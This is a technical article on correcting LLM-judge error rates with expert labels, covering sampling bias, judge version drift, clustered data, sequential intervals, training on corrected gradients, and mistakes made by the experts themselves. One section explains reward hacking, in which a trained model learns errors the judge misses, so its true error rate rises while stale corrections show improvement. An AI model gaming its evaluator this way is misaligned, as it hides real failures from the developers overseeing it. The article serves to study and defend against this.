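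Reweighting fixes this if the developer has recorded the feature that differs. Each English label counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each of the others 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, which restores the correct average of −10. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) uses weights of this kind with PPI, weighting each labelled output by the odds that an output with the same features would be unlabelled.

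As *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out, the developer has to estimate the weights when there are many features. Errors in these estimates cause bias. Large weights also reduce precision. In the example, the 400 labels give about as much precision as 256 equally weighted ones. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise, which is to raise the weights to a power below one. This brings the weights closer together and reduces the variance, but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected.

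Reweighting by language can't help if the experts labelled only the simplest non-English outputs.

### Outputs that experts skip

A random sample can stop being random when experts decline to label the hard cases. Suppose the developer sends them 400 random outputs, and they skip 40 and find 60 errors among the other 360, for an apparent error rate of 16.7%. The rate among all 400 could be anywhere from 15% (60/400), if none of the skipped outputs are errors, to 25% (100/400), if all of them are. This range accounts only for the missing labels, not for sampling error.

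The developer should therefore record every skip and compare the judge's flag rate on skipped and labelled outputs. A higher rate on skipped outputs suggests that errors are missing from the sample. Hansen and Hurwitz's remedy for unanswered questionnaires applies here. A more senior expert labels a random 20 of the 40 skipped outputs, and each label counts twice. If 10 of the 20 are errors, the estimate from the labels becomes (60 + 20)/400, or 20%.

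### Old labels and a new model

When a developer replaces the system under evaluation, old labels describe the judge's mistakes on outputs that the new system doesn't produce. (Training a system against the judge causes a particular shift of this kind, which the next section covers.)

Rogan–Gladen handles a change in the error rate, but when errors are rare, a small change in the judge's behaviour can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose the new system has an error rate of 5%, and its clearer style raises the judge's specificity from 85% to 87%. The judge flags 16.85% of outputs, and using the old specificity in the formula gives an estimate of 2.5%, half the true rate.

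Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen shows how large the effect can be with real answers. On math questions, the correction based on Qwen's labels put Gemma's accuracy about 7.3 points too low. Fiedler calculates that 5.4 of those points came from differences in how the judge graded the two models, and attributes the rest to sampling noise. On engineering questions, with Mistral Large as judge, the same kind of correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points. The true lead was 1.2 points, and the raw verdicts gave 9.3. The interval for ΔJ, the warning sign described earlier, included zero.

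A developer can reuse old labels to choose a judge or plan a sample size, but the estimate itself requires labels for a random sample of the new system's outputs.

### Judges that change

Developers often use a judge through a provider's interface, and the provider can change the model behind it. If the old version graded the labelled outputs and the new version grades the rest, the correction no longer matches the judge's bias. For example, a new version that passes only 80% of good outputs would flag 34% of all outputs in the worked example. The old correction of −10 points would give an estimate of 24%, although the system under evaluation hasn't changed.

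In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 model judges score student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. Severity shifted in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of them, so a developer who tracked only agreement could have missed the shift in the fifth. A provider also withdrew one of the judges during the study.

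A newer version of a judge model isn't reliably stricter or better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Gemma seemed stricter on a specially built test set, but on a wider pool the difference could have been chance. The newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific justification for each. As a result, other proposals replaced 59% of those ranked in the top 30%. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no significant gain in accuracy between successive releases of MiniMax models on any of three datasets in which the judge picks the better of two answers.

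Updating a corrected estimate for a new judge is cheap, because the expert labels describe the outputs and remain valid when the judge changes. As Fiedler notes, the developer only has to run the new judge on the labelled outputs and recompute the correction. At 2 cents a verdict, regrading 400 outputs costs $8. The same version of the judge must also grade all the unlabelled outputs. The interval is then valid even for a judge like the newer Mistral, though a judge whose scores hardly vary would save few expert labels.

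The developer still has to notice the change. Sunkavalli recommends fixing the judge's version where possible and regrading the same set of items on a schedule. Regrading 20 essays caught four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have required about 100.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a set of human-labelled outputs to tell whether the judge or the system has changed. These outputs and labels stay fixed, so any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. If this gap sets off an alarm before the main quality monitor does, or soon after, the method attributes the change to the judge. It did so correctly in all 60 runs in which Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. A stricter grading prompt was harder to identify because it also made the system appear worse, but the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

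*PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as an unchanged judge agreeing less with people because the cases it grades have changed. A fixed labelled set can't reveal this, so detecting it requires labelling a new random sample of current outputs.

### Outputs that come in clusters

A sample can match the population on average and still give a confidence interval that is too narrow. This happens when the developer samples whole conversations, or several answers to the same question, but treats each output as independent. If the judge misinterprets a conversation, it may make the same mistake on every turn.

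Survey statisticians measure the loss with Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

design effect = 1 + (correlation within a cluster) × (average cluster size − 1)

Suppose the 400 labelled outputs are ten turns from each of 40 conversations, and the corrections (Y − λF) within a conversation are correlated at 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so the 400 labels give about as much precision as 108 independent ones. The correct interval is about ±5.7 points. The usual interval of ±3.0 points would contain the target in only about 69% of samples.

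Cluster-robust standard errors repair the interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula for ordinary test scores, which also works with Y − λF as the score:

clustered variance = usual variance + (1/n²) × sum of (score i − mean)(score j − mean)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different outputs in the same cluster. If mistakes within a conversation tend to go in the same direction, the products are mostly positive and the variance rises. The developer can instead use a bootstrap that draws whole clusters, as the software package *evalci* (2026) does.

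Both methods need many clusters. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, so the 40 conversations in the example are too few. With small clustered datasets, Bowyer and colleagues got better intervals from a Bayesian model that includes the clusters explicitly. Spreading the labels across more conversations helps more than any formula. Labelling two turns from each of 200 conversations would reduce the design effect to 1.3 and the interval to ±3.4 points.

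Repeated verdicts from the judge raise the same issue. Fiedler ran one judge five times on each answer and averaged the five verdicts before computing λ. Counting the verdicts as five separate outputs would have overstated N and made λ too large.

### Looking at the results as labels arrive

Expert labels arrive over days or weeks. Recomputing the interval each time and stopping when the result is clear makes a wrong answer more likely. Suppose a developer will release a system only if its error rate differs from 20%, and the true rate is exactly 20%. A single 95% interval wrongly excludes 20% about 5% of the time. If the developer checks ten times at equal steps and stops the first time the interval excludes 20%, the chance of a wrong answer rises to about 19%. Checking after every observation is worse. Li ran a standard 5% test on a rolling window each time a new score arrived, and the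 test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that avoids this problem. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval has its stated coverage at one sample size fixed in advance, while a confidence sequence has it at all sample sizes simultaneously. The developer can therefore stop at any point, for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) traces the idea back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

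One way to build the sequence is by betting. Each candidate error rate has an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets on every new label at odds that would be fair if that rate were the true one. The gambler betting against the true rate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how many labels are collected. At any point, the interval contains the candidates whose gamblers have never reached $20.

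*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) adapts this approach to combine a few true labels with many predictions. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) applies anytime-valid intervals directly to the difference estimator. It builds one sequence of intervals for the average of F and another for the average of Y − F, then combines them.

The freedom to stop at any time makes the intervals wider. In the worked example, a common large-sample construction tuned for 400 labels would give about ±4.6 points at that number, compared with ±3.0 for a single planned look. A developer who commits to exactly ten looks can use an ordinary 99.5% interval at each one, which gives about ±4.3 points at the last. Each interval has a 0.5% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that any of the ten misses is at most 5%.

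## Training a model on corrected judge verdicts

Besides using a judge to measure systems, many developers train systems on its verdicts, because people can't rate enough answers. If the judge favours long answers, the trained model will learn to write longer ones. A similar correction for the judge's error rates can be used in training, but it offers weaker protection than the correction used in measurement.

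### The corrected gradient

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, and each step moves the parameters downhill. When experts have labelled only some outputs, the developer can use:

corrected gradient = (average gradient computed with F over N outputs) + (average of [gradient with Y − gradient with F] over n outputs)

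For fixed parameters, the gradient computed with F has the same mean in both groups, so it cancels. The remainder is, on average, the gradient the developer would get if experts labelled everything.

Suppose the developer trains a filter to predict the probability s that the experts would call an output an error. The simplest filter has one parameter, which sets the same s for every output, and with logistic loss the gradient is s minus the label. Trained on the 20,000 judge verdicts alone, this filter settles at 30.1%. With the corrected gradient it settles at 20.6%, which is the difference estimate from earlier. In a larger filter, each parameter gets its own correction. For example, if the judge flags long answers too often, the parameter that links length to errors gets a larger correction.

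A common shortcut is to pool the labels, using the expert's where there is one and the judge's elsewhere. The simple filter would then settle at 29.9%, because expert labels are only 2% of the data. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) fixes this by dividing the expert corrections by n instead of n + N. It shows that the parameters the developer wants are a local minimum of the new loss but not of the pooled loss.

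Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *DeDPO* that a loss of this kind is equivalent to training on altered labels. Unlabelled outputs keep the judge's verdict, and labelled ones get F + [(n + N)/n](Y − F). In the example, a missed error gets a label of 51 and a false alarm gets −50. Only the 56 outputs on which judge and expert disagree get a label that differs from the judge's verdict. No probability can reach 51, so training keeps pushing up the prediction for a missed error, however high it already is. A large model could memorise those 56 outputs and learn nothing about the rest. Unbiasedness doesn't prevent this, because it holds only for parameters that don't depend on the labels, and the model's parameters depend on the 400 labels after the first pass through them.

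### Noise at each step

Each training step typically uses a small batch of labels, so the gradient is noisy. With 16 expert labels per step and unlimited verdicts, the standard error of the simple filter's gradient is 10 points using the labels alone, 9.0 with the full correction and 7.6 with the best λ. As with error rates, the full correction can be noisier than the labels alone when the judge is worse.

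In *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) adjust λ at every step because its best value depends on how noisy the labels are and how accurate the judge is, which the developer usually doesn't know in advance. They choose λ to make the gradient's squared length small, which reduces the gradient's variance because λ doesn't affect its average. In *PPI-SVRG*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the correction with an older method that reduces noise using gradients from an earlier point in training. They prove that, for a class of well-behaved losses, poor predictions don't slow training but leave the final parameters further from the best ones.

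Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that extra judge verdicts can't reduce the variance of an unbiased corrected gradient below a limit set by the number of expert labels in the batch. Their method therefore allows some bias to reduce noise, by giving the expert correction less than full weight and adjusting that weight during training. For the simple filter with 16 labels per step, their formula gives a weight of 0.64, which lowers the typical error of a step from 7.6 points to 6.0.

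However, the 6.0 points combine 4.8 points of noise with 3.6 points of bias towards the judge's rate (the squares of the two add up to the square of 6.0). Only the noise partly averages out over many steps, so a filter trained with this fixed weight would settle near 23.6% instead of 20%. Frankel and colleagues also describe a variant in which the bias shrinks to zero as training continues.

### What the experiments found

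Shoham and colleagues tested the correction with an age-estimation model that was reliable for only part of the population because it had learned mostly from the faces of people over 30. They trained a second model on its estimates for about 16,500 faces, pooled with 700 true ages, and this model was worse than one trained on the true ages alone. Training with the corrected gradient produced a better model than either.

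Frankel and colleagues worked on preference learning, in which people or a judge choose the better of two answers. In one test, they trained a reward model on about 78,000 pairs, of which 5% had human labels. A weaker model, the teacher, labelled the rest. The table shows how often the trained model chose the answer that people preferred:

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Pooled labels | Unbiased correction | Correction with some bias |
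|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

In the last row, the teacher was an untrained model whose choices matched people's no more often than chance, yet using it raised accuracy by five points. That gain can't have come from information about human preferences. Giving less weight to noisy human gradients may have kept the model from overfitting to them, which would also explain part of the gain in the other rows.

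They also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With 5% human labels, accuracy on held-out pairs was 72%, compared with 69% for the unbiased correction and 64% for human labels alone. Even with 30% human labels, training on those labels alone reached 68%. But the "teacher" labels in this test were the human preferences with 10% flipped at random. Random flips aren't biased towards any particular style, so they are probably easier to overcome than a real judge's biases.

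Pham and colleagues applied corrected DPO to image generators, using 1,250 pairs with human labels and 3,750 with labels from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On one dataset, the larger generator scored 22.57 with the human-labelled pairs alone, 22.61 with pooled labels and 22.83 with the correction. Training on human labels for all 5,000 pairs gave 22.84. On a second dataset, all four scores were between 22.48 and 22.55, which left the correction little room for improvement. The evidence that the correction works comes from uncorrected model judgments. The scores are from PickScore, a model trained on human preferences between images, and a further comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge.

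Pham and colleagues also varied the number of model-labelled pairs while keeping about 1,200 human-labelled ones. With pooled labels, the smaller generator's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 model-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. With the correction, it stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, so extra model labels no longer hurt the score but barely improved it, as expected from the variance floor.

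(The term "doubly robust" has another meaning in preference learning. The method of Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, tolerates a mistake in either its model of preferences or its model of the system before training, which is a different property from correcting a judge with expert labels.)

### Choosing labels for training

Active labelling works for training too. The developer divides each labelled output's gradient difference by the output's chance of being selected for an expert label, and the variance is lowest when that chance is proportional to the typical size of the difference. For the filter, this size is the judge's likely error multiplied by how strongly the output affects the parameters. If the judge is equally unsure about two outputs but one has twice the effect on the parameters, that output should have twice the chance of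 an expert label.

Wang and colleagues extend active inference to fitting models whose loss compares several outputs at once, as ranking does. Their two-stage procedure chooses which outputs to label using a rule designed for the model being fitted. Ordinary active learning, by contrast, looks for labels that improve predictions and needn't preserve an unbiased estimate. Small selection chances are still a problem because they produce large weights, and one output with a weight of several hundred can dominate a training step.

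### A correct average can leave every ranking wrong

A developer might instead correct the judge's scores and then train on them as usual. Suppose the judge gives a padded answer 0.8 and a concise one 0.6, and experts prefer the concise answer. If the judge's scores are 0.1 too high on average, subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.7 and 0.5. The average is now right, but training still favours the padded answer.

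In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the correction has essentially no effect. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the group's average. GRPO subtracts that average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive λ, changes essentially nothing.

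The corrected gradient can do better because it compares the updates that the expert labels and the judge's verdicts would each produce. If experts consistently prefer concise answers in the labelled sample, the correction pushes the model towards concise answers. For GRPO, Frankel and colleagues standardise the expert and judge scores separately before calculating each gradient, because standardising a blended score would give the wrong correction. However, the correction fixes only the average update to each parameter. In the worked example, 40% of flagged outputs are good, and the correction can't identify which ones.

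### Correcting the judge group by group

*Multicalibration* adjusts a judge's probabilities to match how often people prefer the first answer, both overall and within many overlapping groups, such as pairs where the first answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), posted in October, does this without retraining the judge:

1. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and style.
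2. The method takes the difference between the two lists and compresses it.
3. An algorithm searches these differences and the judge's confidence for groups where the judge is systematically wrong, using pairs with human labels.
4. It adjusts the judge's confidence in those groups, which can change the preferred answer.

The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the tests covered five preference datasets. The median reduction in calibration error was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best competing methods reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. Telling the algorithm which pairs belonged to the known bias groups reduced the error further.

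The method can miss a bias that the lists of numbers don't capture, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups. It also needs many labels. The datasets had between 709 and about 74,000 labelled pairs, with four fifths available for calibration in each test, and the largest errors remained in the smallest dataset. With 400 labels, a group that makes up 5% of outputs would have about 20. In the worked example, estimating the judge's bias in that group from those 20 labels would give a standard error of about 8 points. Predicting human choices on existing answers is also an easier test than serving as a training signal, because a model in training can move towards answers where the judge is still wrong.

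### When the model learns what the judge misses

A simple form of optimisation is to discard every output the judge flags. In the worked example, this reduces the true error rate from 20% to 2.9%. But the judge misses every error that remains, so its sensitivity on the surviving outputs is zero. The raw judge rate is also zero, and the old corrections give estimates of −10% (difference estimator) and −20% (Rogan–Gladen).

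Training can go further and make the system worse. An error that the judge passes earns the same reward as a good answer, so a model can reduce its flags by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to catch. Suppose it learns the second, and true errors rise from 20% to 30% while the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%. Specificity stays at 85%. For every 1,000 outputs:

| | Before training | After training |
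|---|---|---|
| Errors the judge flags | 180 | 150 |
| Errors the judge misses | 20 | 150 |
| Good outputs the judge flags | 120 | 105 |
| Total flags | 300 | 255 |

The raw judge rate falls from 30% to 25.5%. If the developer keeps using the labels from before training, the estimates are:

difference estimator = 25.5% − 10 points = 15.5%

Rogan–Gladen = (0.255 + 0.85 − 1)/0.75 = 14%

Both show an improvement from 20%, although the true rate is now 30%. The difference estimator shows a drop of 4.5 points, with the narrow interval (about ±0.9) that occurs when two models share labels. The changes in the earlier examples of mismatched samples were unrelated to the judge's mistakes, but here training rewards those mistakes, so the mismatch tends to hide the damage.

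Models exploit flaws in their training signal, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Frankel and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which models trained on their own outputs (self-play) stopped improving or got worse after reward hacking and a loss of variety in their answers. Frankel and colleagues' own experiments don't show whether the correction prevents this when experts supply the labels. The reward-model and DPO tests measured accuracy on existing pairs, and the GRPO test used mathematics problems whose answers a program could check.

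### Paying for fresh labels

To keep the correction unbiased, the developer needs expert labels on the model's current outputs. These outputs change at every step of GRPO, so Frankel and colleagues obtained trusted scores for new answers at each step. A program can provide such scores cheaply, but experts can't. If experts labelled eight answers to each of 16 prompts at $20 a label, the labels would cost $2,560 per step, or $1.28 million over 500 steps.

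A developer could instead pause after each stage of training and label a new random sample. At $20 each, 400 labels cost $8,000 per stage. The judge's verdicts also save fewer labels, because training has weakened their correlation with the experts' labels. In the example, ρ² falls from 0.43 to 0.14, so even with unlimited verdicts, each expert label is worth 1.16 labels used without the judge, down from 1.75.

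Detecting the problem costs less than measuring it precisely. With 100 fresh labels and the best λ, the interval would be about ±8 points, narrow enough to rule out 15.5% in roughly nine samples out of ten. The developer could also have experts check 50 random outputs that the judge passed, for $1,000. On average, they would find about ten errors in outputs from the trained model, compared with one or two in outputs from before training.

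## When the experts themselves are wrong

Fresh labels keep the correction up to date but don't fix mistakes in the labels themselves. Every guarantee about bias and coverage concerns θ, the rate the experts would report, which excludes any real errors they overlook.

Suppose the outputs are legal answers, and an error means that the answer gets the law wrong. The experts catch 70% of real errors and wrongly flag 2% of sound answers. The formula that links the judge's rate to the experts' rate also links the experts' rate to the real rate, r:

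0.20 = 0.70 × r + 0.02 × (1 − r)

r = 0.18/0.68 = 26.5%

Out of 1,000 answers, about 265 are wrong. The experts flag 185 of those and miss 80. They also flag 15 correct answers, so they flag 200 in total.

With 400 labels and the best λ, the interval typically runs from 17% to 23%. It contains the real rate in about 1% of samples. With 1,600 labels, it would run from about 18.5% to 21.5% and would essentially never contain the real rate. The developer can't detect this error from the calculation, because its only standard is the experts' labels.

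### Slips and shared mistakes

Having several experts label each output removes some mistakes but not others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model from psychology and survey research that splits labelling error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the labeller's stable habits, and momentary lapses, such as those from fatigue. A second reading can catch a lapse, and a stricter colleague can offset a lenient one. But if an item misleads everyone with the same training, more experts with that training will make the same mistake.

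The next table shows the error rate by majority vote in the example, where the real rate is 26.5%:

| Experts per output | All mistakes are independent slips | All experts make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| 7 | 23.1% | 20.0% |
| 21 | 25.8% | 20.0% |

Even if every mistake is a slip, using seven experts per output closes only about half of the gap. Agreement between experts doesn't show that they are right, because two experts who share all their mistakes would never disagree. Two who slip independently would disagree on 14% of outputs.

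Chew and colleagues applied their model to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first. The variance between items, which reflects difficulty and is the part that extra annotators are least likely to remove, was 0.55 on the model's scale, compared with 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between rounds of labelling. The analysis counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus, so it couldn't detect mistakes that all four annotators made.

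### A judge that is right where the experts are wrong

Now suppose the judge never makes a mistake. It flags 26.5% of outputs, which is the true error rate. Compared with the experts' labels, though, it appears to raise 80 false alarms and miss 15 errors in every 1,000 outputs. The developer would measure its sensitivity as 93% and its specificity as 90%. The average of Y − F is −6.5 points, so the difference estimator lowers the estimate from the correct 26.5% to 20%.

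A judge that copied all the experts' mistakes would have a ρ² of 1, while the flawless judge has a ρ² of 0.56. A developer who picks the judge that best matches the experts would therefore choose the one that copies their mistakes. Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate new tests. *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests*, a paper on mental health, explains that studies typically underestimate a new test's accuracy when they have no sound standard to compare it with.

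Expert mistakes could matter more as judges improve, since a judge that looks up every citation may find errors that a busy lawyer misses. Experts can recheck outputs that they passed but the judge flagged. This can uncover real errors, but it can only raise the estimated error rate, because it skips the outputs that experts failed. It also can't catch errors that both the judge and the experts missed.

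### Better labels for part of the sample

The most reliable remedy is to check some of the outputs with a better method. Depending on the task, the developer could run the code against tests, verify a proof formally, have a senior panel spend a day on each answer, or wait to see whether a prediction comes true. These results are then used to correct the experts' labels, just as the experts' labels were used to correct the model judge's. Dorner and colleagues make this point about crowdworkers, whose labels also need correcting if the majority label doesn't consistently match the desired one.

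The remedy works only if the better method correctly measures what the developer cares about, and the developer randomly selects the outputs it is applied to, with known probabilities. Using later outcomes as the better method often violates the second condition, because they exist only for answers that somebody acted on.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, combine all three kinds of label by using the augmented estimator twice:

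1. Predict the better label from the judge's verdict and the experts' labels. Correct those predictions with the outputs that received the better label.
2. Use the results in place of expert labels to correct the judge's verdicts on all the outputs.

Suppose a random 100 of the 400 labelled outputs get the better check. If the judge's verdict adds no information about real errors beyond the expert label, the interval is about ±6.2 points, compared with ±8.6 from the 100 checks alone. The ±6.2 interval is twice as wide as the original, but it is centred on 26.5%.

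Chew and Williams estimated a regression slope from 50,000 simulated items. Two human coders labelled about 10% of the items, and an adjudicator settled the labels for between a tenth and a quarter of those. The simulation covered three scenarios with 1,000 repetitions each. Treating the coders' majority label as the truth gave intervals that never contained the true slope, because the coders tended to mislabel the same hard items. The two-step correction's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. The correction's typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the adjudicated labels alone in two scenarios, and about the same in the third, where the coders and the classifier were poor.

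They also estimated a simple rate. The coders' mistakes nearly cancelled out on average, but the intervals built from the majority labels contained the true rate in only 43% to 82% of repetitions. The estimates varied more from one repetition to the next than the intervals allowed for.

Many labelling teams send only disagreements to an adjudicator. In the worked example, with two experts who make mistakes independently, this raises the estimate from 20% to 24.1%. The estimate still falls short of the true rate because both experts miss 9% of the real errors. If the experts make all the same mistakes, there are no disagreements to adjudicate and the estimate stays at 20%. Chew and Williams recommend checking disagreements more often but giving every output some chance of being checked. They also show that any bias in the adjudicator's judgments carries over to the estimate.

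### Inferring the truth from agreement

Sometimes there is no better method. Latent-class models then treat the true status of each output as unknown and infer it from the pattern of agreement between imperfect labellers. Hui and Walter introduced this approach for diagnostic tests in 1980, using two tests on two populations. Here the "tests" could be the experts and the judge, and the populations the outputs of two AI systems. For a system with real error rate r:

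chance that both flag an output = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × r + (1 − specificity₁)(1 − specificity₂)(1 − r)

Similar equations give the chances of the other three combinations. The four chances add up to 1, so each system gives three independent numbers. Two systems give six, enough for the six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two error rates. According to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, R tests need at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) populations, so with three labellers one system is enough.

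*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions. The populations must have different rates, each test must work equally well in both, and the tests' results must be independent given the true status. The second assumption is doubtful for model judges, whose sensitivity and specificity often differ between the systems they grade. The third means that the judge is no more likely to miss a real error that the experts missed than one they caught.

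Dawid and Skene had applied a similar idea to groups of human labellers in 1979. As Chew and colleagues describe it, the Dawid-Skene method alternates between inferring the true labels from the current estimates of each person's reliability and updating those estimates from the inferred labels. People who usually agree with the others get more weight, so the method treats a shared mistake as a sign of reliability. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) also combines several possibly wrong annotations of each item, and is meant for coders who make random mistakes under a clear coding rule.

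Shared errors can make these models' estimates wrong without any sign of it in the data. Suppose about 30% of real errors look exactly like sound answers to both the experts and the judge, and the experts always recognise the rest. If the experts' and the judge's other mistakes are unrelated, a model with two groups fits the data perfectly, but the groups are "recognisable errors" and "everything else". The model estimates an error rate of 18.4%, which is further from the real 26.5% than the experts' own figure, and an expert sensitivity of 100%.

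Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested how well the usual checks detect dependence between tests' errors. They simulated four tests under 504 combinations of conditions, with two of the tests making related mistakes on diseased patients. A model that assumed independence tended to underestimate how common the disease was and to overestimate the sensitivity of the two related tests, typically by 9 points and sometimes by almost 40. Checks on individual pairs of tests identified the related pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly pointed to the two unrelated tests 50% to 65% of the time.

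Researchers can instead build the dependence into the model. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did this for two blood tests because both measure the same biological process. Experts and a language model read the same text, and a fluent wrong answer can mislead both, so it seems right to allow for dependence here too. But Okkaoglu and colleagues warn that allowing every pair to be dependent typically leaves too many unknowns to estimate from the data.

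### Trying a range of expert error rates

A developer without better labels can still show how much the answer depends on the experts' accuracy. Solving the first equation of this section for r, with the experts' rate at 20%, gives these real rates:

| Real errors the experts catch | No sound outputs flagged | 2% flagged | 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28.6% | 26.5% | 23.1% |
| 80% | 25.0% | 23.1% | 20.0% |
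| 90% | 22.2% | 20.5% | 17.6% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 18.4% | 15.8% |

If the developer believes that the experts catch 70% to 90% of errors and flag at most 5% of sound outputs, the real rate could be anywhere from 17.6% to 28.6%. Applying the same calculation to both ends of the 17% to 23% interval widens the range to about 14% to 33%. More labels from the same experts would narrow this wider range only towards 17.6% to 28.6%. Both ranges assume that the experts' error rates fall within the developer's chosen limits, which the 400 labels can't confirm.

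False flags matter most when errors are rare. If experts wrongly flag 1% of sound outputs, they could flag 1% of all outputs even if none contained a real error.

### When the experts' verdict is the target

The argument so far depends on there being a fact for the experts to get wrong. For matters of taste or policy, there is arguably no such fact. When a company measures how often its chatbot's replies break its content policy, breaking the policy may just mean being judged to break it by the people who interpret it. On this view, an individual can still make a mistake, but the group can't be wrong about its own standard. Chew and Williams take this view of subjective tasks and define the true label as the one that the adjudication process would assign.

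This seems right for such tasks, but the developer then has to say whose verdict counts and what happens when experts disagree. Lee and colleagues assume either that experts agree or that a rule fixed in advance settles any disagreement. They acknowledge that, for subjective preferences, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments instead of a single label.

The rule can change the answer a lot. Suppose each of 1,000 outputs could go to three experts. All three would flag 130 outputs, exactly two would flag 50, exactly one would flag 110, and none would flag the rest:

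| Rule for calling an output an error | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All three experts flag it | 13% |
| At least two flag it | 18% |
| Average share of experts who flag it | 20% |
| At least one flags it | 29% |

If the developer sends each output to one expert chosen at random, the labels estimate the 20% figure. The usual interval of 17% to 23% is valid for that target but excludes two of the other three targets. A safety team that wants to count every output a qualified reviewer would object to needs the 29% figure, which requires several labels per output.

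Chew and colleagues suggest having annotators assess each other's labels to find out whether a task has one standard or several. If acceptance depends mainly on the item, a single standard is plausible. If some annotators consistently accept one another's labels and reject other people's, the group probably interprets the task in different ways, and a majority vote would hide those differences.

### How far experts disagree

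Even carefully selected experts can disagree widely. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Sovrano AI, 47 business specialists graded six models' answers to 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe, with two specialists grading each answer independently. Their rankings of the answers to a question had a Kendall correlation of 0.34. This measure is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, so the specialists agreed on about 67% of pairs. Their overall quality scores had an ordinary correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for a checklist of specific requirements, which suggests that experts agree more when asked narrower questions.

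For 33 questions, the person who wrote the question also wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts graded it without knowing where it came from. About 8% of these answers did not meet the passing standard. Either some of the ideal answers were poor or some of the graders were wrong, and the grades aren't enough to tell which.

The judge in the study, DeepSeek v4-Pro, agreed with individual experts more than they agreed with each other, with a Kendall correlation of 0.47 for the rankings. This may be because the judge's rankings contain less random noise than one person's, though they could still be biased. Arnal and colleagues dismiss the agreement as an artefact of the judge giving higher scores than the experts to the best models and lower scores to the worst, but stretching the scale can't raise the Kendall correlation, which depends only on order.

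Arnal and colleagues also compared results from the ten strictest and the ten most lenient graders. Both groups ranked the models in essentially the same order, though the strict group did not clearly separate the top two. The choice of experts therefore mattered little for ranking those models, but it matters more for estimating an absolute error rate, because stricter experts mark more answers wrong even when they rank the models identically.
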